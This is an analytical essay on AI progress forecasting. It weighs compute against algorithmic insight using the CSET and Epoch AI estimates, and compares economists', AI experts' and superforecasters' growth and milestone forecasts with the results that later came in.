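A survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, seems to suggest the opposite. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *The Main Resource is the Human*. CSET carried out the survey in June and July 2022 (CSET, *Compute Survey 2022*), several months before ChatGPT came out.

According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 67% of the 410 respondents worked in universities and 29% in industry. Asked to explain the success of their most important recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as important, 52% large amounts of compute, and 51% unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would spend the extra money first on people, and only about a fifth on more or better compute.

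The answers were more mixed when respondents described projects that had run into trouble. They had abandoned or rejected projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute, but over three-quarters of those who had revised a project gave insufficient compute as a reason. CSET also found that the researchers who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough. *Resource Democratization*, a later conference paper by Rebecca Gelles and colleagues based on the same survey, also reports more concern about talent and data than about compute.

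These results are consistent with the AI Impacts surveys. A project's leader has roughly the same computers as competitors with similar budgets, so skill may decide which project succeeds. Over ten years everyone's computers improve, which can move the whole field forward without giving any one project an advantage. CSET's respondents seem to have recognised the difference, as 59% said computing power had been the main driver of the field's progress over the past decade.

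"Talent" also covers much more than insight. A laboratory might most need an engineer who can keep thousands of chips working together, or someone who is good at finding errors in data. Researchers who would rather hire people than buy chips therefore don't necessarily expect those people to have brilliant ideas.

The charge that researchers overstate the part played by insight has more support in what they expect next. Only 40% of CSET's respondents thought computing power would be the main driver of progress over the following ten years, and many of the rest expected algorithms to replace it. Gilbert + Tobin quotes CSET's warning that this may reflect the interests of researchers, who tend to value progress through sheer computation less than progress that needs their creativity. That would be the bias Sutton described. But expecting a change isn't necessarily a bias, because computing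 power can't grow at its recent rate forever.

In an article for The Hill, Musser argued that AI policy should respond to the field as a whole and "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". This is reasonable advice for a government that wants to help ordinary researchers, but it is less useful for forecasting, because the anomalous models are most likely to determine when AI reaches human level.

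### Effective compute

To check researchers' beliefs against the record, we need a common unit for better algorithms and larger computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses effective compute, which is defined as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Efficiency here means the compute an old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach it. If the old method needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP and the new one needs 10^22, the new method's efficiency is 3. A laboratory that uses the new method with 10^22 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

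Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so compute's share of the growth is

log 5 / log 15 = 59%

Now suppose compute starts growing only twofold a year while efficiency continues as before. Effective compute grows sixfold, and compute's share drops to 39%. A thousandfold gain takes 3.9 years instead of 2.6. Algorithms account for more of the progress, although they are improving no faster than before. Some of CSET's respondents may have had this in mind when they expected algorithms to become the main driver. (CSET's 59% and 40% are percentages of respondents, so their resemblance to these figures is a coincidence.)

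Efficiency is much harder to measure than compute. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made one of the best-known estimates in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Their range for the halving time ran from 5 months (5.3 times a year) to 14 months (1.8 times a year). They concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to better performance than improved algorithms had.

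An older estimate on the AI Impacts website is that algorithms contribute 50% to 100% as much as hardware, which would make hardware's share between half and two-thirds of the total. Epoch AI's more recent review found much greater uncertainty, with ranges for algorithmic progress running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The review's author gives a best guess of 10 times a year, including training after the initial stage, and an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The next table shows what these figures would imply if compute grew fivefold a year.

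| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis of the figure | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest value in Epoch AI's review | 94% |
| 2 times | Low end of the author's 80% range | 70% |
| 2.8 times | Ho and colleagues | 61% |
| 10 times | The author's best guess | 41% |
| 50 times | High end of the author's 80% range | 29% |
| 300 times | Highest value in the review | 22% |

A researcher who thinks compute and algorithms have mattered about equally is well within this range, and so is one who gives algorithms two-thirds of the credit. The measurements are too uncertain to show that either researcher overstates the role of algorithms.

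Part of the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon score so highly on a test that it can't distinguish between them. One way to estimate efficiency gains is to choose a level of performance, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Sometimes only a handful of models qualify, and one line drawn through so few implied that efficiency grew 30,000-fold a year.

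The other approach is to fit a statistical model to compute, performance and release dates together. Epoch AI's reviewer did this in one of his own papers by assuming that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. He now accepts that the assumption was clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting it could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

It is also hard to tell when two very different models perform equally well. METR (2025) notes that earlier studies often measured how accurately a model predicts text, which misses the benefits of training a model to reason before it answers. For a survey of forecasters, METR defined equal performance by the models' relative economic value, as judged by a hypothetical panel of experts. This definition is closer to what matters, but nobody can calculate it from published scores.

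Even a reliable figure for efficiency wouldn't measure insight, because efficiency includes every source of improvement except more training compute. The Epoch AI writer thinks much of the gain comes from better data, an argument he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Companies trained early language models on web text with little sorting. They now filter that text, choose the mixture carefully and generate examples of the tasks they want a model to do. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

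Better data can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed about 3% as much compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Some work on data requires ingenuity, but much of it consists of many small improvements to collections of text, which rarely make academics well known. To the extent that better data explains the gain in efficiency, Hanson's account of progress and his complaint about academics are more plausible.

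### Ideas that need a large computer

The best evidence that insight matters is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all leading language models have used since. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design for handling text. As Epoch AI describes the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when both designs used about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend held up to 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3, the transformer would be over 20,000 times as efficient.

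The value of the idea therefore depended on how much compute people used it with, which makes the credit hard to divide. Let progress be the number of times the LSTM's compute would have to grow tenfold to match a result, starting from 10^15 FLOP:

- Switching to the transformer without adding compute gives log 6.3, or 0.8 tenfold steps.
- Raising compute to 10^23 FLOP without changing the design gives 8 steps.
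- Doing both gives 8 + log 20,000, or 12.3 steps.

The first two gains add up to 8.8 steps, so the other 3.5 appear only when someone makes both changes. The transformer gets 7% of the progress if we credit those 3.5 steps to compute, and 35% if we credit them to the transformer. Neither division is wrong, and more data wouldn't help us choose, because the 3.5 steps needed both changes. This may be why AI Impacts respondents gave answers that added up to more than 100%.

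Most of the 20,000-fold gain came from the transformer and from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. With the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text does better. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested contributed very little.

This challenges Hanson's view of intelligence. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view, and the transformer looks like one. If two innovations produced most of the gain, language models are closer to the last row of the table of innovation sizes than to the first.

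He could fairly reply that the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP, so their figure for 10^23 FLOP depends on a trend continuing through a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. They also gave little attention to better data and to later stages of training, where many of the small improvements may be. They estimate that efficiency at 10^23 FLOP improves 2.23 times a year, well below the 10 times that Epoch AI's author considers most likely. Small improvements they didn't test could account for some of the difference.

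The transformer supports Sutton more clearly. It removed the need to process a sentence one word at a time, so many chips could work on the whole text at once. It mattered so much because it let laboratories use more computation, and it contained hardly any built-in knowledge of grammar or meaning.

The decision to scale up also came from an insight. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improved smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increased. That gave companies a reason to spend far more on training than they would otherwise have risked. Calculations of effective compute count the resulting growth entirely as compute, although the companies might not have paid for it without the finding. Sutton's lesson is also a general theory about what drives AI progress, and believing it in 2019 gave a laboratory an advantage.

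Ideas still matter, even though compute is important. The industry researcher quoted in 2017 pointed out that people knew how to train multi-layer neural networks decades before they had computers powerful enough to make them useful. Modern AI needed both that method and the more powerful computers.

### How a belief in insight affects a forecast

Overrating insight can make a forecast too late. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs a missing idea can't predict its arrival by extrapolating from compute, and may add decades to allow time for someone to find the idea. A researcher in 2015 who thought fluent conversation required a new theory of meaning would have expected it much later than it came.

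The news article *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, by zohaibahd, reports a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought adding more compute and data to current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers depend on what they count as a current approach. Models trained to reason use much the same networks as earlier language models, with an extra stage of training. A respondent who considers that stage a new idea could say that scaling alone wasn't enough, while one who considers it an extension of the old approach could say that scaling is still working.

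Overrating insight can also make a forecast too early. If only one idea is missing, somebody could have it next year, and AI might then leap ahead. In his interview, Hanson explained how this raises the odds of early arrival even when the average wait is the same. Suppose two people both put human-level AI two hundred years away on average. One expects a single breakthrough with the same chance every year. The other expects steady progress through many small steps and thinks the wait could be 10% longer or shorter.

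For the first person, the chance in any year is 1/200, so the chance of human-level AI within *n* years is

1 − (199/200)^*n*

The first person's view gives human-level AI about a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within about 138 years. The second person sees almost no chance of it within even a hundred years. But the first person must also accept a 13% chance that it still won't exist after four hundred years, which the second person would consider practically impossible. Someone who believes in a single breakthrough should therefore give higher odds to both very early and very late arrival, so we can't correct for a bias towards insight by moving researchers' dates in one direction.

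The same belief affects forecasts of the feedback loop in AI research. If most gains in efficiency appear only in larger training runs, automated researchers will soon need more chips, however many ideas they have. The Epoch AI author doesn't know whether this need for chips outweighs the higher estimates of efficiency, which make an intelligence explosion more likely.

A long period in which compute barely grows would be the best test of these views. If ideas and better data can replace compute, AI should keep improving at close to its old rate. In the earlier example, if compute stopped growing and efficiency didn't suffer, progress would slow to threefold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years. It would take much longer if efficiency gains depend on larger training runs. Epoch AI's author notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew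 little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than gains that appear only at larger scale. One year is a short test, but it suggests that laboratories can make progress for a while without much more training compute and without a new theory.

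## Economists, AI researchers and forecasters on the same questions, and who was right

Economists, AI specialists and superforecasters all expect the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year until 2030, although most of them expect AI to improve a great deal by then. They disagree more about what would happen if AI could do most work better than people. In the few forecasts that can be checked so far, forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and superforecasters underestimated it more than AI specialists did.

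### Growth under three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected answers to the same questions from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 policy researchers who work on AI, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Answering took eight hours on average. The main results combine the company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts", so they don't show separately what people who build AI think.

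Respondents gave a probability to each of three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all the software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. Under rapid progress, AI does most mental and physical work better than people and finishes years of research in months or days. An ability counts even if nobody is using it, but only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

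On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. None of the descriptions covered AI progress stalling, so anyone who expected a stall had to choose slow progress. The table shows the median answers, with growth as a yearly average.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2025–29, if rapid | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth, 2045–49, if rapid |
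|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 19% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% up to 2030 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, but hardly above the 2.4% of the previous five years. It also fits their other answers. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

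0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5

Rapid progress adds little to this sum because economists thought it unlikely and expected little growth from it. With the same probabilities but growth of 30% a year under rapid progress, the explosive rate that Davidson considered plausible by 2100, the last term would rise from about 0.5 to 4.2, and the forecast from 2.5% to 6.2%.

Economists most often justified their caution by saying that new technologies take time to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason for caution about the years before 2030, when the AI in the rapid scenario would have only just arrived. It is less convincing for 2045–49, because by then machines would have been able to do most work better than people for at least fifteen years. Such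 machines, unlike electric motors, could also help with their own adoption. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data they were shown.

Economists expected larger effects on employment. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expected that share to fall to 58.3% in 2050, or to 55% if AI progress is rapid. By comparing the slow and rapid scenarios, Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall to 55%, or about ten million jobs. The median economist still expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

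### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people make very different growth forecasts mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will advance, and less because they disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI or how well it can replace human services. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread.

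Their method separates disagreement about how likely rapid progress is from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. They illustrate it with two imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Pooling the two forecasts gives average growth of 7.6% under rapid progress and 2.24% otherwise, a gap of 5.36 points. (A counts for more in the 7.6% because A thinks rapid progress is more likely.) Both forecasters are 15 percentage points away from their average probability of 25%. Their disagreement about AI therefore adds

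(5.36 × 0.15)² = 0.65

to a total variance of about 6.05, which is 11% of the total. Their disagreement about growth within each scenario adds only 3%, and the remaining 86% is uncertainty that each of them has individually.

The real economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 came out very differently:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
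| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% |

Economists were mostly unsure. Where they disagreed, it was almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy. The AI experts showed the same pattern more strongly on some questions. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the outcome within each scenario accounted for 62% of the variance, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounted for less than 1%.

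The calculation for A and B helps explain why the last figure in the table is so small. The published shares imply that economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If so, raising the probability of rapid progress from 5% to 30% changes someone's growth forecast by about a quarter of a point. If they had expected it to add ten points, the same differences in probability would have contributed a hundred times as much variance.

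Cunningham could therefore be right about some people, and Karger and colleagues about others. If someone thinks very capable AI would cause explosive growth, their growth forecast depends almost entirely on whether they expect such AI to arrive. Few of the economists seem to think it would have that effect, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry.

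The 16.1% may also include some disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so two people who disagreed about which of those was more likely would appear to disagree about economics. For growth to 2030, this probably accounts for no more than about 2% of the variance, because the median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. The problem is more serious for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. People who imagine the same rapid progress until then may disagree about whether AI will keep improving for another twenty years.

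### Computer scientists and economists

A second survey gives better evidence that economics matters. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute included a shortened version of the questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. Karger and colleagues compare the results with their own.

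The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the other survey, but the growth forecast to 2030 was still 2.5%. This is roughly what we should expect, because if a scenario adds one percentage point of growth, making it ten percentage points more likely raises the forecast by only 0.1 points.

The panel's 51 computer scientists are the group here closest to AI researchers. They gave rapid progress a 15% chance, lower than the economists did, but expected faster growth, at 3.0% a year. If progress was rapid, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5.0%, compared with 3.0% for the median economist, and a quarter of the computer scientists expected at least 9.3%. The computer scientists also expected rapid progress to have a larger effect on work, with only half of adults in the labour force by 2050.

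The economists surveyed were slightly more optimistic about AI than the computer scientists, so scepticism about AI doesn't easily explain this difference. The two groups disagreed about how the economy would respond. Economists know from studying earlier technologies how slowly they spread, but computer scientists may have a better idea of what it would mean for AI to do most jobs. The survey can't show which kind of knowledge is more useful here, because nobody has yet seen an economy with AI that can do most jobs.

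### Forecasts of faster AI research

AI might also speed up its own development. In a 2025 pilot study, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029.

The question used effective compute as its measure of progress. The answer would be yes if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had been growing tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

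The AI forecasters gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought that AI beating people on day-long research tasks would reveal little, since many of them already expected it by 2027.

The superforecasters and AI forecasters remained far apart on what would happen to society. The pilot asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year or a disaster as bad as the Covid-19 pandemic. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, while the AI forecasters' was above 18%. Asking them to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast didn't close the gap.

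This looks like the pattern Karger and colleagues found, in which people agree more about AI than about its effects. But the written answers suggest that the groups were imagining different kinds of AI. The AI forecasters generally assumed that progress at three times the usual speed would mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split. Some of the apparent disagreement about society may therefore have been disagreement about AI. METR calls the results only suggestive, and in groups this small one or two people can move a median. The AI forecasters were also unusual, because METR chose them for experience in forecasting AI or in technical research, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

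### When the LEAP panel expects AGI

The heads of AI companies have warned that AI far beyond human ability is close. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of LEAP's early forecasts fell far short of this. The median expert still gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of very hard mathematics problems.

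In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. Under its definition, a commercial AI system has to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. It also can't cost more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, experts expected it by 2050 and superforecasters by 2047.

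The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. In that case, experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date for an even chance is nearer 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

Even 2050 is later than the 2042 that AI Impacts found for HLMI in its 2024 survey, although HLMI includes physical work. The gap may be partly because LEAP's question requires AI to beat top professionals in every occupation. The respondents also differ, and a question that depends on most of a panel agreeing may produce later dates than one about what machines can do.

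Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel raised its rating of AI's likely effect by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Results that forecasters had thought unlikely

Superforecasters had good reason to move, judging by a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons to make predictions on 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

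| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One such surprise could be bad luck, because an event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve, but four in the same direction are harder to explain that way. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

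The experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, or because they were optimistic about their own field. The climate questions support the second explanation. Climate experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

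Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. These results favour the outside view for short-term forecasts, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.

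### Forecasts for 2026 that AI has already passed

LEAP's experts also underestimated AI on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the panel's forecasts came out, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

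GPT-5.2 reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early, but that version of the test had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% meant about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment on the results, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three, so GPT-5.2 increased the total by only two. The experts were too cautious by about three problems, which isn't much evidence about AI in general.

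The panel's forecasts for METR's tests of long software tasks look too cautious as well. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, AI could complete 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The median member of the public expected that task length to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, the median expert 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast, and only 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year remaining. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts could still turn out right only if progress on this measure almost stopped.

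### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys cover physical tasks as well as tests, and the forecasts were too late for some and too early for others. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and chatbots could do this by 2023. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so then.

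Respondents may have underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. In 2023, they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal by 2045. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. If even a few meet the standard of a top journal, AI will have reached the milestone about 19 years early.

Mathematicians haven't finished checking the manuscripts. Many include a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI says the results without one could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that it proves the statement in the manuscript, and journal referees must judge whether the theorem is new and important enough to publish. For now, the manuscripts are strong evidence that 22 years was too long, but they don't prove that AI has reached the milestone.

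Overall, researchers' forecasts of the 2016 milestones were only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Researchers were too cautious about essays and too optimistic about laundry, so neither example represents their forecasts as a whole.

### Practitioners who expected too much

The best-known failed forecasts gave dates that were too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1985 they were still far from being able to. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. It took almost forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion.

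In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on AlexNet helped start the deep learning boom, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI programs have become good at finding particular problems in scans, but radiologists also deal with unusual cases, discuss results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton later said that he had been thinking only about reading scans. He was an expert in image recognition, but his forecast also depended on how hospitals work.

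Predictions about driverless cars missed by very different amounts. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. He was about three years too early, as Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in 2020. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, but in 2021 people were still driving nearly all of them.

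These predictions are famous because they were wrong. Nobody collected everything that AI researchers predicted in 1965 or 2016 and counted how much of it came true, so these examples show that experts can be badly overoptimistic but not how often they are. Brin and Zimmer also had commercial reasons to sound confident. The tournament and the surveys are better evidence because the organisers recorded every answer before anyone knew the outcome.

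### Test scores and use in the world

Recent forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while many famous predictions were too optimistic about its use in hospitals or on roads. A plausible explanation for both errors is that a new model can raise test scores immediately, whereas adoption is slow and real-world use demands more reliability. Answering 95% of questions correctly is an excellent exam result, but a car that handled only 95% of junctions correctly would probably make a mistake on a drive across town.

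Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Chess is as clear a test as any, yet Simon and Newell predicted success about thirty years too early. They were also too optimistic about mathematical theorems, where researchers in 2023 may have been too pessimistic by almost two decades. Laundry doesn't fit well either, because the survey asked what robots could do, not whether people had bought them.

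The period may matter as much as the type of question. Simon was writing when computers were extremely weak, and the forecasts from 2022 onward came just as companies were sharply increasing the compute they used for training. Most of the underestimates are also survey medians, while most of the overestimates are public statements by confident individuals. A fair comparison would need the same people to forecast both test scores and actual use at the same time.

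Karger and colleagues have collected some forecasts of actual use, asking what share of working hours would involve help from generative AI. They put the share at 3.35% in 2024. The median economist expected 10.1% in 2030, or 24.2% if AI progress was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes LEAP questions on financial losses from cybercrime and on when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. If panels prove to have been too cautious about test scores but too optimistic about use, the explanation will have much better support.

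### How much a few results can settle

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament all depended largely on language models improving quickly, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence for the experts. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities in the table, which gives all four outcomes together a 0.2% chance according to the experts and about 0.003% according to the superforecasters. That would favor the experts by a factor of 65. Treating the four results as a single event reduces the factor to about 2.8, the typical ratio between the two groups' probabilities on one question. The true factor is somewhere in between, and probably closer to 2.8.

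The tournament result also comes from one period. In 2022, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts expected. A permanent ranking of the two groups based on the tournament would have missed this change.

Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose forecasts about the distant future to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute grouped the tournament's participants by their accuracy on the questions that had been resolved, and found almost no relationship between accuracy and how likely participants thought a global catastrophe was by 2100.

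More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.
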